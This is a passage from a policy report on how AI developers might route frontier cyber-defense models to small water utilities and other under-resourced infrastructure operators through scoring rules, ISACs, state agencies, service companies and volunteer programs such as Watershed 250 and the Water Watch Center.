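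The same rule can account for dependence and clustering. If the small system supplied a hospital, and evacuating that hospital would add $3 million to L, the score would rise from 6.0 to 15, far above the score for helping the hospital directly. Corman's project takes roughly this approach. All of its changes are at water utilities, and he expects hospitals to get most of the benefit. If instead a contractor had set up twelve such systems in the same way, and each repair after the first cost $1,000, repairing all twelve would cost $16,000 and score 22.5.

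### How far to trust the numbers

Nobody knows these inputs well, including p. CISA counted more than 100 targeted systems in July, out of nearly 49,500 community water systems. That gives a chance of about 0.2 percent a year, a twenty-fifth of the 5 percent in the table. The small system would then score 0.24, meaning each dollar would prevent 24 cents of loss in a year. Five percent might still be right for a utility with an exposed controller. That would be the rate if 100 attacks all fell on a group of about 2,000 such utilities, but nobody has published a reliable count of how many there are.

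Finding out whether a utility has an exposed asset is therefore more useful than refining any of the other inputs. The utility's size is a poor substitute for this information. CPO Magazine reports that CISA found the July attackers were indiscriminate and could hit systems of all sizes, including some with mature security programs.

L is hard to settle because the rule measures all harm in dollars. The hospital's $5 million covers disruption. If an attack were also likely to cause one death, and the program valued preventing it at $10 million, a figure in the range US agencies use, the hospital would score 3.2 and pass the larger water system. Corman notes that when ambulances divert to hospitals farther away, heart patients can do worse within minutes. Leaving deaths out of L puts hospitals at a disadvantage, perhaps unintentionally.

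The little evidence available about a is discouraging. The Cyber Readiness Institute's *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support* reports that many utilities with fewer than 10,000 customers have aging systems and hardly any IT or security staff. Corman quotes the same institute's conclusion that free resources alone rarely lead to operational improvements. Neither finding gives a number for the table, but both suggest that 0.5 is generous for an operator who receives only advice.

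If p is too high by the same factor for every operator, the ranking doesn't change, although the case for spending the money at all might. The ranking can change when the errors differ between operators, so it would be reasonable to treat scores within a factor of three as tied. The two water systems in the table are then tied, but the small one is still clearly ahead of the hospital. A program could break ties by calling operators to ask about storage and backups, or by drawing lots.

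### Operators who score badly because they are poor

An operator can score low because of the very problems the program exists to solve. An operator with no staff is less likely to act, which lowers a, and a remote town costs more to reach, which raises c. Tisdale says a small community pays three to five times as much per resident for security tools as a large one does. If helping the 2,500-person system cost $15,000 instead of $5,000, its score would fall to 2.0, below the larger system's.

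The program can answer most of this objection by treating a as something it can pay to raise. If an operator is too busy to follow instructions, the program should score the town using the cost of a visit instead of marking it down. Remote places will still cost more to help. A program that cares about the worst-off has to decide how much prevented loss it will give up for them, and setting aside part of the budget, perhaps a fifth, is more honest than adjusting the inputs until the preferred towns rank highest.

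Using the whole budget to help the worst-off operators first has a different weakness. The poorest utility in a state may badly need new pipes. But if it runs its pumps by hand and has nothing connected to the internet, a cybersecurity program has almost nothing to offer it.

Open applications do more harm to small operators than the formula does, because they screen operators out before anyone calculates a score. Tisdale, who helped build the federal State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program while at the White House, told Congress that it fails rural water utilities. She called funding that leaves out the utilities at highest risk "a sorting mechanism." Applicants must compete, pay part of the cost themselves and wait to be reimbursed for the rest, which favors towns with professional grant writers and spare cash.

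The newer programs are lighter, but an operator still has to find them and apply. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* has applicants describe what they protect and how credits would help their team find and fix vulnerabilities, and it doesn't promise them a place. The question about the team doesn't fit an operator that has none. The Department of Energy also made small electric utilities compete for help. In 2023 it offered $8.96 million in money and technical help through a three-phase prize for cooperatives, municipal utilities and small investor-owned companies, according to NLR's *New Prize Supports Rural and Municipal Utilities in Strengthening Cybersecurity Posture*. Contests are good at finding utilities that are ready to use the money well, but they will miss the ones that don't know they have a problem.

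Giving every operator an equal share makes sense for help that costs almost nothing to extend to each one, such as a warning that a particular controller is under attack, but very little sense for a technician's time. The $10 million behind the 500 places would come to about $220 for each of the 45,000 water systems that serve fewer than 10,000 people, enough for a letter and a phone call. Spread over 500 utilities, it is $20,000 each, enough for equipment and several visits.

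A program can also contact operators who haven't applied. It would get a list of small utilities from the state, call them, and ask about exposed equipment, storage and backups. This costs more per recruit, and some operators will suspect a scam. But it is the only approach that would find the imaginary town, whose operator doesn't know the modem is open to the internet and so has no reason to apply. Corman's project takes a middle course by accepting nominations. A hospital or an emergency manager can nominate a water utility that would never have applied on its own.

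I think a program officer should call first, give everyone the cheap warning, and assign the expensive visits in order of score, keeping the reserved fifth for places that cost too much to qualify by score.

### Which sectors need help most

The published evidence mostly favors helping water utilities first, though nobody seems to have measured water, hospitals, electricity and local government on the same scale. Fortune (2024) reported that about 70 percent of the water utilities federal officials inspected over the previous year violated standards meant to prevent intrusions. CyberScoop reports that about 80 percent of US water systems lack even basic security practices. Neither figure shows that the smallest utilities are worst. A survey that Tisdale cites found critical or high-risk vulnerabilities at 97 drinking water systems, but those systems serve 26 million people, an average of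 about 270,000 each.

The argument for helping small water systems depends more on how little help they get. The energy sector has a Department of Energy office with roughly $200 million a year for its cybersecurity, according to Tisdale, while four agencies share the work on water and none is in charge. S&P Global reports that small electric utilities also have their own association's program to assess their defenses. An electric cooperative may be just as short of security staff as a water utility, but it has more sources of help.

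Hospitals have the strongest competing claim. Corman says ransomware and data theft had ravaged health care at a time when attackers had largely left water alone, which implies a higher p. People can also die within hours when a hospital stops working. A single hospital can't control some of this risk. When ransomware hit Change Healthcare, a company that processes medical payments, it disrupted operations at 74 percent of US hospitals, and better security at a rural hospital would not have prevented it. That is a reason to help suppliers, but rural hospitals would still face direct attacks on their own computers.

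Local government and water overlap so much that ranking them separately makes little sense. Local governments and special districts own most water utilities, and security competes with schools, roads and police for money, as Axios' *Cyberattacks expose U.S. water vulnerabilities* (2026) points out. In a very small town, the same person may look after both the billing computer and the pumps. Program staff who visit to help with one should also check the other.

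Much of this comparison comes from Corman and Tisdale, who were both speaking at a hearing about water. A hearing about hospitals would have had different witnesses, and they would probably have ranked the sectors differently. Water looks like a reasonable place to start because its small operators have had the least help and because other services stop when the water does. That isn't a reason to turn away an independent rural hospital that has no security staff, especially if the program is already working on the water system that supplies it.

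## Routing access through sector coordinators and state agencies

AI developers are badly placed to contact the operators at the top of the list directly. Ee and Kraprayoon doubted that developers have the staff or know enough about small facilities, and a town clerk may well reject an unsolicited call offering free AI. Other organizations already send these operators warnings, inspect them or lobby for them. A developer could give one of those organizations access to a frontier model, and that organization's analysts could run the model for hundreds of operators, who would not need to log in themselves.

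### How this would reach the town

A developer and an agency in the imaginary town's state could sign an agreement that covers which models the agency may use, for what work, and how long the developer keeps the data. The developer would then vet one organization instead of thousands, and the agency would give the developer the names of the analysts who will log in. An agency working for utilities would probably also need the second approval that Anthropic requires of contractors.

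The agency also needs the town's permission, because probing someone else's computer without permission can be a crime. A one-page agreement is enough if it lists the devices the analysts may examine, forbids them to send test traffic to the controller while it is running the pumps, and gives the operator a number to call if something looks wrong. The contractor should sign too, since it holds the controller's password.

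The town dropped out of direct access at the step of connecting its data, and the agency can do most of that work. An analyst can ask the operator for photos of the labels in the cabinet, and the contractor for the modem's settings and a copy of the pump program. If the contractor set up a dozen pumphouses, the analyst can ask for the settings and programs for all of them in the same call.

The analysts run the model on the data they have collected and discard the false alarms. They ask the operator how long the tank lasts, then rank the remaining findings. Next, they send instructions the operator can forward to the contractor, or they send a technician. Afterwards, someone checks from outside the network that the modem no longer responds.

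The operator only has to sign a form, take some photos, answer questions and unlock the pumphouse. Everything else depends on the agency, and the organizations that might fill that role vary widely.

### The candidates

Developers could route access through information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs), such as WaterISAC, the Multi-State ISAC (MS-ISAC), and those serving the electricity and health sectors. The other candidates are government agencies and trade associations.

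| Intermediary | Power over operators | Reach among small operators | Staff and money |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS-ISAC | None | Thousands of public bodies, including utilities and public hospitals | Own analysts; lost its federal agreement in 2025 and now charges members |
| WaterISAC | None | About 420 community water systems | Dues, with free places for some rural utilities |
| E-ISAC (electricity) | None, but a rule enforcer runs it | Power companies across North America | Charges on the electricity industry |
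| Health-ISAC | None | Hospitals that pay to join | Dues |
| Sector risk management agency | Varies by sector | The whole sector on paper | Federal budget, much larger for energy than for water |
| State cyber command | Usually none over utilities | Any operator in the state that asks | State budget; most states have no such agency |
| State water regulator | Can order repairs that protect drinking water; much less clear for cybersecurity | Every public water system | Many inspectors, few security specialists |
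| Trade association | None | About 31,000 rural utilities, in the case of the National Rural Water Association | Traveling technicians, dues and federal grants |
| National cyber agency abroad | Varies by country | The whole country, though the law often covers only larger operators | National budget, usually with a strong technical staff |

ISACs mostly send out reading material, though they seem a natural choice because they already handle security information. In April, WaterISAC told members in *Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) that the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in attacks was shrinking to hours. It directed them, chief information security officers in particular, to a strategy briefing with talking points for their boards. That is useful to a big-city utility, but less so to a town that has no such officer. Running a model for members would be a new line of work for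 an ISAC.

State water regulators have the best list of operators because they know every public water system. Their inspectors visit each community system, usually every three years. In 2023 the EPA issued an interpretation that would have used those visits to check cybersecurity, but later withdrew it. Inspectors could still ask, without any new rule, whether there is a modem in the control cabinet. But these agencies hire engineers and chemists rather than security specialists, and an operator may hesitate to show a weakness to an office that can issue fines.

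Trade associations have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. The National Rural Water Association's members know its circuit riders, technicians who travel between small systems to help with leaks, pumps and paperwork. NRWA (2024) announced that it would work with the White House and the Department of Agriculture on a one-year study of circuit riders who specialize in cybersecurity. UChicago Harris reported that the association has also vouched for outside experts in a project that matches volunteers with small utilities. The association can't compel anyone to act, and it would have to hire or borrow analysts. It may still be the best point of contact for a town of 900 if another organization supplies the analysts.

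Outside the United States, a national agency can often route access by itself. The European Union's NIS2 directive requires every member country to run an incident response team, and operators covered by the law can ask that team to scan their systems. But the directive mostly leaves out organizations with fewer than 50 staff and modest turnover. If the town were in Europe, it would probably be too small to be covered there as well.

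### OpenAI and MS-ISAC

On September 3, 2026, the Center for Internet Security, the nonprofit that runs MS-ISAC, announced a pilot with OpenAI. Governments and infrastructure operators of different sizes, regions and levels of security experience will use OpenAI's technology to find weaknesses, confirm and rank them, and support repairs, guided by the center's list of basic security measures (Center for Internet Security, 2026). OpenAI promised to pair the access with guided training and hands-on help for an initial group of public agencies and water systems. The pilot lasts six months, according to Cybersecurity Dive, so it should finish around March 2027. The center will then publish guidance and lessons for others.

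Participants in the pilot use the model themselves. MS-ISAC contributes its members and experience, and someone helps participants as they learn, but neither organization has described MS-ISAC's analysts running the model for members who can't. The pilot is closer to direct access with tutoring than to the arrangement the town needs.

A tutor could be enough for many local governments. StateScoop's *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 80 percent of local government respondents had fewer than five dedicated security employees. Tyler Scarlotta of the center told StateScoop that a city or county office may have only one IT or security employee, who is busy with daily tasks. With training and someone to call, that person might get through a list of findings. We can't draw conclusions from the survey about places like the town, which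 have nobody to train.

Neither organization seems to have published the number of participants or any results. The mix of participants will be valuable if the final report breaks down its results by participant size, because an average across a state agency and a village would hide the village's results. The center and OpenAI are also writing up the lessons of their own program, which both would presumably like to continue.

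The pilot came after MS-ISAC had lost its main federal support. StateScoop reported that CISA ended its cooperative agreement with the center in 2025 and moved to grants, free tools and direct assistance. The center objected that the cuts would leave state and local governments vulnerable to foreign attackers. MS-ISAC used to be free to join but now charges for membership.

Even a modest fee is awkward for a very small town, because the operator has to explain to the council what an information sharing center is and the council has to find the money. The members most likely to leave are those with nobody to read the bulletins, and these are the same operators a defender access program is meant to find. A state could buy membership for all its local governments at once, or a developer could pay the fees as part of its program. The developer could also insist that help not depend on membership.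 The center's announcement describes participants as "including members" of MS-ISAC, which suggests that the pilot may be open to others.

Developer funding is a fragile substitute for a federal agreement. The pilot's six months are enough to find weaknesses, but a single repair can take three months if the contractor has a waiting list and the council meets only once a month.

### Project Watershed 250

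Texas is trying a version in which outside experts do more of the work. The White House Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates federal cybersecurity policy, launched a water cybersecurity pilot called Project Watershed 250 with the state's governor in San Antonio on August 31. The office's director, Sean Cairncross, oversees the project with Texas Cyber Command, a state agency that lawmakers created in 2025 with $135 million, according to Route Fifty's *White House launches water cybersecurity pilot in Texas* (2026). A retired vice admiral who once commanded the US Navy's cyber fleet runs the agency.

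Utilities pay nothing for assessments, authorized attempts to break into their networks, or help with repairs. Axios' *Trump administration launches new program to secure water systems* lists thirteen companies that provide these services, including Microsoft, Google, Palo Alto Networks, Dragos and the engineering firm Parsons. The list also includes Reflection AI, which makes open-weight models, but not Anthropic or OpenAI. The project is therefore better evidence about the coordinator's role than about how to distribute a leading developer's most restricted models.

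Texas Cyber Command connects utilities with the companies and supplies threat intelligence. It had also sent Texas operators its own analysis of the controller attacks in other states, through a state information-sharing organization it runs. The EPA and CISA are "federal partners," but the published plans give little detail about either agency's role.

At a conference in September, Cairncross said he began with one state because earlier administrations kept announcing 50-state solutions to the water problem, after which "people roll their eyes and move on," according to Cybersecurity Dive. He also rejected the idea of writing utilities a check and leaving them to work out the details, and said other sectors would follow. The same article describes the project as a 60-day pilot, but Cairncross called it a six-month program at the launch, according to CyberScoop's *‘Watershed 250’ test program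 in Texas looks to private sector*. Six months would take it to the end of February 2027. The 60 days may have been the length of a first phase, or a mistake.

According to the state's announcement, Texas has more than 3,000 wastewater plants and more than 7,400 public water systems, including places like schools and campgrounds with their own wells. About 4,600 of the water systems are community systems, according to Kurrant's *Texas And White House Launch Free Cyber Defense Pilot* (2026). Kurrant, a small trade site, also reported that neither the governor's office nor Cairncross's office had published a budget or a target number of utilities at launch. Three months later, there still seem to be no public enrollment figures or results.

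Without that number, it is hard to tell whether the project is a demonstration at a few dozen utilities or the start of a statewide program. The agency's own reserves are thin for a statewide program. Its volunteer incident response team had about 178 members in August, according to GovTech's *Texas Cyber Command Joins Federal Water Sector Cybersecurity Pilot*, which is one for every 26 community water systems. Parsons said in a press release carried by Kurrant that it already supports more than 400 electric and water utilities across the country, and its field engineers may help rural water systems more than anything the software companies have donated.

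Texas Cyber Command uses a familiar intake process in which interested operators send an email. The governor's office emphasizes small and rural utilities, but as with any open application, those that don't know they need help won't apply.

In *Project Watershed 250* (2026), eSecurity Planet doubted that small utilities could maintain donated protections after the companies leave. A monitoring tool with an annual license will probably stop being useful within months if nobody reads its alerts. A modem that a technician has moved behind a protected gateway will stay there, though somebody has to keep the gateway updated. If the project's managers have to choose, they should prefer repairs that need the least attention later.

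Most states couldn't copy the arrangement quickly, because they have no cyber command. Kurrant expects them to fall back on emergency management offices or drinking water regulators, which have far less cybersecurity expertise.

### Mussington's proposal for federal agencies

David Mussington, the former CISA official who criticized Glasswing for protecting organizations that were already protected, proposed in HSToday that sector risk management agencies extend Glasswing's access to small water utilities, rural electric cooperatives, regional hospitals and smaller industrial operators. These agencies have a legal duty toward their sectors, and he regards them as the main federal channel to operators with few resources. He thought the Office of the National Cyber Director could decide the matter with the National Security Council, without completely redesigning Glasswing.

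The proposal leaves open what an agency would do with the access. The agency could nominate operators, who would then receive the model themselves, but the town would again have a login and nobody to use it. Or the agency's own staff could run the model and send out results, which would help the town but would turn a policy office into a service provider. The second reading fits his argument better, but it is also more expensive.

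Sector agencies aren't equally ready to route access. The Department of Energy has its own cybersecurity office and could plausibly run a model for a few hundred electric cooperatives. The EPA, the only sector agency for water, has much less money for cybersecurity. Water utilities need the help more, but a trial with cooperatives would be easier to set up and would resolve most of the practical questions.

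Anthropic would also have to agree, since Glasswing was a private company's program. This has been less of an obstacle since October, because a sector agency could now apply for its own place in the Specialized Access tier. The tier allows up to 25 users, about the size of the team a first trial would need.

CISA published a playbook in 2025 on how AI companies and their users can voluntarily share information about incidents, and the federal AI cybersecurity clearinghouse handles security flaws. Neither gives sector agencies an AI model they can run for operators.

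Mussington also proposed a public test of how well AI systems attack industrial equipment. The government would move from monitoring to active defense once models completed four of seven steps. That would have been too late a trigger for helping small utilities, because the July attackers didn't need a new flaw and may not have needed AI.

### Operators who belong to nothing

Any program that works through membership organizations misses the operators who never joined. WaterISAC reaches less than 1 percent of community water systems, and the systems outside it are disproportionately small.

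The best approach is to use one organization's contact list and another's analysts. A state regulator can supply operators' names and phone numbers, which are already public, without being involved in what follows. A circuit rider can introduce the analysts to the operators. Another option is a help center with no membership, such as the Water Watch Center, which opened in August and had sign-ups in 26 states by late November (Teale, 2026, *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help*). Each of these still has to reach operators who don't think they have a problem, and a phone call from someone they already know is likely to work best.

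### Too many findings

A model can produce findings much faster than people can check them. If 1,000 utilities join and the model reports ten possible weaknesses at each, analysts would have 10,000 findings to check. At two hours each, that would take eleven people about a year. An ISAC or state agency that planned for two analysts would fall far behind within months, and the urgent findings would be mixed in with the rest of the backlog.

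Small utilities tend to buy the same few controllers and modems, though, often from the same contractors. If the 1,000 utilities have only 40 different setups between them, the analysts can check ten findings for each setup, which takes 800 hours, and then spend ten minutes confirming each finding at each utility. The total is about 2,500 hours, or the work of fewer than one and a half people. These numbers are invented and 40 is probably optimistic, but the time saved is the main reason to prefer an intermediary to a thousand separate users.

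The time needed for visits doesn't shrink in the same way. At a day each, 1,000 visits would keep four or five technicians busy for a year. If a program spends its money on analysts and leaves the repairs to the operators, it will identify open modems accurately, but many are likely to stay open.

The agency can also limit what it sends. Three findings that the contractor can fix this month will help the town more than forty ranked by severity. If nobody can repair a flaw yet, the analysts should report it to the manufacturer and tell the operator only if unplugging something would block an attack.

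Emergencies make the backlog worse. In early December CISA was responding to numerous incidents involving AI-backed tools across federal, state and local governments and critical infrastructure, Jonathan Greig reported in The Record, and Texas Cyber Command was helping another state agency recover from an attack. The people who respond to these incidents are often the same ones who would check a small town's findings. An agreement with an intermediary should name at least one analyst who keeps working with small operators during emergencies.

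### Regulators and public records

Small utilities have some reason to be wary of government help. Several states went to court to stop the EPA's 2023 attempt to regulate water systems' cybersecurity, and CyberScoop presents Watershed 250 as a contrast to it. An operator who thinks a finding may be cited as a violation will be tempted to refuse access.

The electricity sector has a workable model. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation writes and enforces reliability rules for the grid, and it also runs the Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center. It keeps the center separate from its enforcement staff so that a power company can report a weakness without reporting a violation to its regulator. A state water regulator acting as an intermediary would need a similar separation, with different staff for each role and a written promise that nobody will use a finding to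 impose a fine. In Texas, Cyber Command coordinates and has no reason to fine anyone, but the EPA, a regulator, is a partner. Utilities should ask before they sign whether the EPA will see their individual results.

If the intermediary can't share what it finds with the regulator, an operator can learn about an open modem and ignore it for a year, and the people who know can't do anything about it. An agreement could address this by letting the intermediary go to the regulator only when a weakness could make the water unsafe and the operator has refused repeated offers of free help.

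Public-records law is a more technical worry, and easier to overlook. Once a finding reaches a state agency, it is a government record, which people can generally request. Because the town is also a government, its copy may be open to a request even if a private nonprofit sent the finding, and the council may have to approve the repair at a public meeting.

Existing law can address most concerns about disclosing vulnerability findings. Texas law, for example, makes computer network vulnerability reports confidential. A 2002 federal law protects information from records requests and use by regulators, but only if operators voluntarily submit it to the Department of Homeland Security under a special program and follow that program's procedure. A lawyer should find out which protection applies before the first finding goes out, because a small town can't be expected to. The town's meeting agenda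 can list an upgrade to pumphouse communications without giving the reason.

### One map of everyone's weaknesses

An effective intermediary will collect information that would also be useful to an attacker, including which utilities have security gaps, how their pumps work and which repairs are overdue. Texas Cyber Command, for example, says one aim of Watershed 250 is to map needs and vulnerabilities across the whole sector.

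State agencies are not necessarily secure intermediaries. The same researchers whose survey StateScoop cites found that only 46 percent of state governments met a benchmark for good security practice, compared with 35 percent of local governments. On December 2, the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality, which regulates the state's water systems, lost its website and phone lines. Greig (2026), in *Texas investigating cyberattack on state environmental agency*, reported that the agency confirmed a cyberattack and that employees were told to stay off its network. Cobler (2026), in *Cyber incident disrupts Texas environmental agency operations*, noted that the agency gave little detail about the effects. Nobody has said that the attackers took records about water utilities, and the commission does not run Watershed 250, but it is the kind of agency another state might choose as its intermediary.

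After the September 11 attacks, Congress required water systems serving more than 3,300 people to send copies of their vulnerability assessments to the EPA, which had to keep them under tight security. Under a 2018 law that replaced this arrangement, utilities keep their own assessments and only certify to the EPA that they have completed them.

A program can leave the detailed findings with the operator or the contractor. The coordinator or state agency would keep what it needs to help other towns, such as that a certain modem ships with remote access turned on, and delete the rest once someone has confirmed the repair. It does need names for repairs in progress, so that list should be short and few people should be able to open it.

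When analysts use a developer's hosted model, the developer may keep a second copy of the data, as Anthropic does by default, and that copy must be protected too. Running the model locally avoids this. In KOTA's *Texas becomes testing ground for new defense against attacks* (2026), a Reflection AI executive described the company's part in Watershed 250 as open-weight models "running on a utility's own systems." The town has no computer suitable for that and nobody to look after one, but a visiting technician might bring a small model on a laptop. It would be weaker than the best hosted models, which matters for finding new flaws but hardly at all for reading a modem's settings.

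A stolen map that listed only open modems would just save an attacker some time, since anyone can already find them with an internet scanning service. It would be far more dangerous if it included pump programs, network diagrams and passwords, because these would show how to do damage once inside. Analysts should therefore never store passwords, and should treat pump programs as the most sensitive data they hold.

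### Choosing an intermediary

An agreement can settle most of the questions below, but not the first two, because a contract cannot give an organization relationships with small operators or people who can drive to them.

1. Which small operators has it talked to in the past year? Ask for names and call five of them.
2. Who will go to the pumphouse when the operator can't make the repair? "The utility's contractor" is an acceptable answer only if someone has asked the contractor.
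3. How many findings can its analysts check in a week, and what do they do with the rest?
4. Will it help operators that haven't joined, paid or applied?
5. Can it, or anyone it shares results with, fine the operator?
6. Which public-records laws cover the findings, both in its files and in the operator's?
7. Where does it keep the findings, who can open them, and when does it delete them?
8. Who works on small operators during an emergency?
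9. When does its funding run out, and who will the operator call after that?

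## Paying service companies and volunteers to do the work

Coordinators and state agencies can find small operators and check their systems for weaknesses, but few employ anyone who can reprogram a pump controller. The imaginary town's contractor does this work regularly. A developer could therefore give its model to the people who already maintain or protect small operators' systems, so that the operator can focus on running the water supply.

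Several kinds of organization could do this work. A managed security provider monitors its customers' computers remotely for a fee. An integrator designs and programs control systems, as the town's contractor did. Equipment makers write the software inside the controllers, and volunteer groups send security professionals who work for free.

### Who does what

The company has access to the model, and the town never logs in. OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* describes two ways to arrange this. In a managed service, the partner's trained staff stay "hands-on-keyboard" and the customer receives the results. In a product integration, the partner builds the model into a tool its customers already use and limits what the model can do there. The managed service suits the town better because the town would need someone to operate even a familiar tool.

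The contractor can already get into the town's network through the modem. A managed security provider would need its own access, usually through software on the office computer or a small sensor in the pumphouse that copies network traffic and sends it out. Each extra connection is another way an attacker could try to get in, so the provider should first ask whether the contractor can send it the settings instead. An equipment maker doesn't need access to the network, since it can search its own code for flaws and publish a patch.

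The operator should approve any change to equipment that runs the pumps, because only the operator knows how full the tank is and whether the second well is working that day.

The contractor who knows the wiring left the modem open, and a security company that knows how attackers work has never seen the pumphouse. Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI Gives Approved Security Providers Access to Advanced Daybreak Cyber Models*, advises smaller providers to stay within the services they already support and bring in a specialist for the rest. For the town, a security company could run the model on the settings from all dozen pumphouses and, after the contractor makes the repairs, check them from outside.

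### Four programs

Four programs that started between August and October 2026 use some version of this arrangement.

| Program | Who does the work | Whom it serves | Progress by late November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical Infrastructure Defense Program (Anthropic) | Eleven founding partners, with Anthropic's engineers | The partners' customers | Several partners use Claude on their own or customers' systems; no figures |
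| Daybreak Defense Network (OpenAI) | Partners' staff, or products with the model built in | Mostly large organizations | More than 35 products and services; no figures for small operators |
| Water Watch Center (National Rural Water Association and DEF CON Franklin) | Five security companies, plus volunteers | Water utilities serving fewer than 10,000 people | About 100 utilities in 26 states have made contact |
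| Community Cyber Resilience Foundation (Accenture, Dragos and SANS) | Accenture installs Dragos's tools; SANS trains staff | Up to 500 US utilities with under $100 million in revenue | No figures |

Unlike the Water Watch Center and the foundation, the developers' programs were not designed around small operators, but they have the strongest models. Neither the Center nor the foundation depends on a frontier model.

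### The developers' partners

Anthropic's partners use its models, on-site engineers and threat research to find and fix weaknesses in their customers' systems. The partners include the consultancies Accenture, Booz Allen Hamilton, Deloitte and PwC; the security companies CrowdStrike, Dragos, Insane Cyber, Nozomi Networks and Palo Alto Networks; and the equipment makers Hitachi and Rockwell Automation.

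The list partly addresses an earlier complaint. In May, Nextgov/FCW's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* reported that OT companies and their trade groups were pressing for access to Mythos Preview. Dragos later joined Project Glasswing and says it used the model to look for unknown flaws in its own products. That is a sensible place to begin, because a flaw in software that guards many plants could let an attacker into all of them.

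Anthropic (2026) wrote that Glasswing's partners had found many vulnerabilities but that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk." Johnson reported that Anthropic describes the new partners as a small cohort that will help it learn which strategies are practical. Sabin noted that Anthropic didn't specify whether partners get free use of the models or who covers the computing costs. If partners have to pay, they will probably start with customers who can reimburse them.

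The best argument that this might change comes from one of the partners. Insane Cyber's *From 120 Hours to 10 Minutes* reports that a frontier model took about ten minutes to produce a solid first pass on a real industrial investigation that would have taken one of the company's best analysts roughly 120 hours. Insane Cyber sells this kind of work, and a first pass still needs checking. But if checking took 12 hours, one analyst could handle ten investigations in the time one used to take. Small customers would then cost much less to serve, although traveling to their sites would take as long as before.

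OpenAI's network began in August with 16 large security providers, including IBM, Ernst & Young and KPMG, according to CyberScoop. A company applies, OpenAI reviews the proposed service, and OpenAI's engineers help build and test it. The uses that OpenAI showcases include sorting alerts, checking cloud systems and vetting other AI software, but OpenAI doesn't mention pumps or industrial controllers in any of them. Sophos's managed service may come closest to what a small operator needs. In that service, a model checks whether an attacker could actually exploit a weakness, and an analyst reviews the advice.

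Most of these partners have little reason to look for customers like the town, because winning its business takes nearly as many meetings as winning a city's and brings in a tiny fraction of the fee. Ee and Kraprayoon saw the same problem with products. A developer could offset it by charging partners less for model use if they serve a set number of small operators. It could count an operator only after confirming a repair, so that partners couldn't meet the quota by sending out reports.

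The town's contractor is an exception, because it already has a dozen small customers and gets paid to visit them. But it is too small to be an obvious recruit for either developer. A program meant to reach pumphouses should recruit regional integrators directly, and perhaps ask Rockwell for the names of those that install its controllers.

### What the volunteers found

The Water Watch Center grew out of DEF CON Franklin, a project that sends volunteer security experts to small water utilities. The rural water association started Franklin in late 2024 with the DEF CON hacker conference and the University of Chicago's public policy school. By this summer, 27 volunteers had worked with 21 utilities in seven states, and six of those utilities were still active in the project, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

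The volunteers mostly did basic work. They helped utilities change default passwords, turn on two-factor authentication, map their networks and write plans for responding to an attack. Almost none of the utilities had such a plan. In Wilder, Idaho, a town of about 1,500, superintendent of public works Chelsie Johnson made the changes her volunteer suggested after a handful of meetings. She then showed officials from neighboring towns how to set up two-factor authentication.

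Five of the seven utilities that the rural water association recruited for the pilot are still active, compared with only one of the 14 that joined later. The low number is less worrying because Franklin's founder, Jake Braun, says most volunteers were there to fix particular problems and then stay available by phone. But some utilities dropped out when lead pipes or chemical contamination took up their time. The published account also doesn't show how many of the volunteers' changes are still in place.

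Franklin had recruited nearly 450 volunteers by August, according to Municipal Sewer & Water's *Water Watch Center launches to defend rural utilities from cyberattacks* (2026), which means it had sent out about one in 17. Finding utilities and preparing both sides for the first meeting seems to have been slower than recruiting volunteers. Even if all 450 took on one utility each, they would reach only 1 percent of the 45,000 systems small enough for the center's help.

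Franklin also studied security companies' free offers to water utilities and found most of them useless. Braun called them "free like a puppy." Some offers required the utility to buy an expensive device to use the free license, and others produced data that only a paid consultant could interpret. Before accepting an offer, an operator should ask what the utility will have to buy, do and decide in the first year.

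### Who answers the alert

The Water Watch Center pays five security companies to help it reach more utilities: Defendify, L1 Secure, Legato Security, Rapid7 and Sentinel Technologies. They provide managed detection and response, in which software on a customer's network reports suspicious activity to the company. Volunteers connect each utility to the service, and Braun told Channel Dive that this step had turned out to be one of the most expensive. The companies already had water customers, and each works a little differently, so the center can compare them.

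When the software detects a possible attack or weakness, the company alerts the utility and sends a report. The utility then fixes the problem or asks for a volunteer. In the town, the alert might reach someone at 2 a.m. who has to clear snow at five. Braun described a utility with two employees, one of whom also ran the town's Fourth of July parade. "We can send them alerts all day," he said, but "there's nobody to go do anything with it."

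The software may also be installed in the wrong place. If the company puts it only on the town's billing computer, it won't detect an attack like those in July, because the attacker would reach the controller through the modem without touching that computer. The volunteer who maps the network during setup might find the modem, which could protect the town more than the monitoring that follows. The center should record both the number of alerts and what volunteers find and fix during setup.

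In November the center said it had heard from utilities in 26 states. Teale reported more than 100 utilities, while Industrial Cyber Brief's *Nearly 100 small water utilities seek free cybersecurity monitoring* (2026) put the number slightly lower. These utilities may not all have been receiving help. Geller (2026), in *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help*, described the service as already helping utilities in those states, but Industrial Cyber Brief reported only that the first systems were in round-the-clock monitoring. About 30 utilities a month have contacted the center. At that rate, it would need nearly 30 years to hear from 10,000, and Braun wants tens of thousands. The rate could rise, since the center has begun working with Maryland's cybersecurity program to find rural utilities there, especially those that supply military and intelligence sites.

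The Community Cyber Resilience Foundation fits the pumphouse better. Dragos's tools are made for industrial networks and help a utility identify its devices and deal with their weaknesses. Accenture installs and configures the tools and provides continuing support. The offer includes hardware, which avoids one of the problems Franklin found, and Greig reported that participants face no time limit. However, SANS's training is useful only to a utility with staff to train. If the 500 places go mostly to utilities with an IT department, the program will be easier to run, but the foundation will learn little about helping a town without one.

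Accenture and Dragos are also partners in Anthropic's program. They could analyze the foundation's data with a frontier model and send each utility a short list of repairs, which would be one of the most direct ways to use such a model to help small water systems. Greig's account of the launch doesn't include such a plan.

### Traveling engineers and a service corps

Ee and Kraprayoon propose sending people along with the technology. They want policymakers to fund engineers who would work inside operators' organizations, as engineers from the software company Palantir do with its defense and intelligence customers. They also take up an idea from Kamile Lukosiute of GovAI, an AI policy research group, for national programs in the tradition of AmeriCorps, the US public service program, that would train people and send them to defenders who can't afford to hire engineers.

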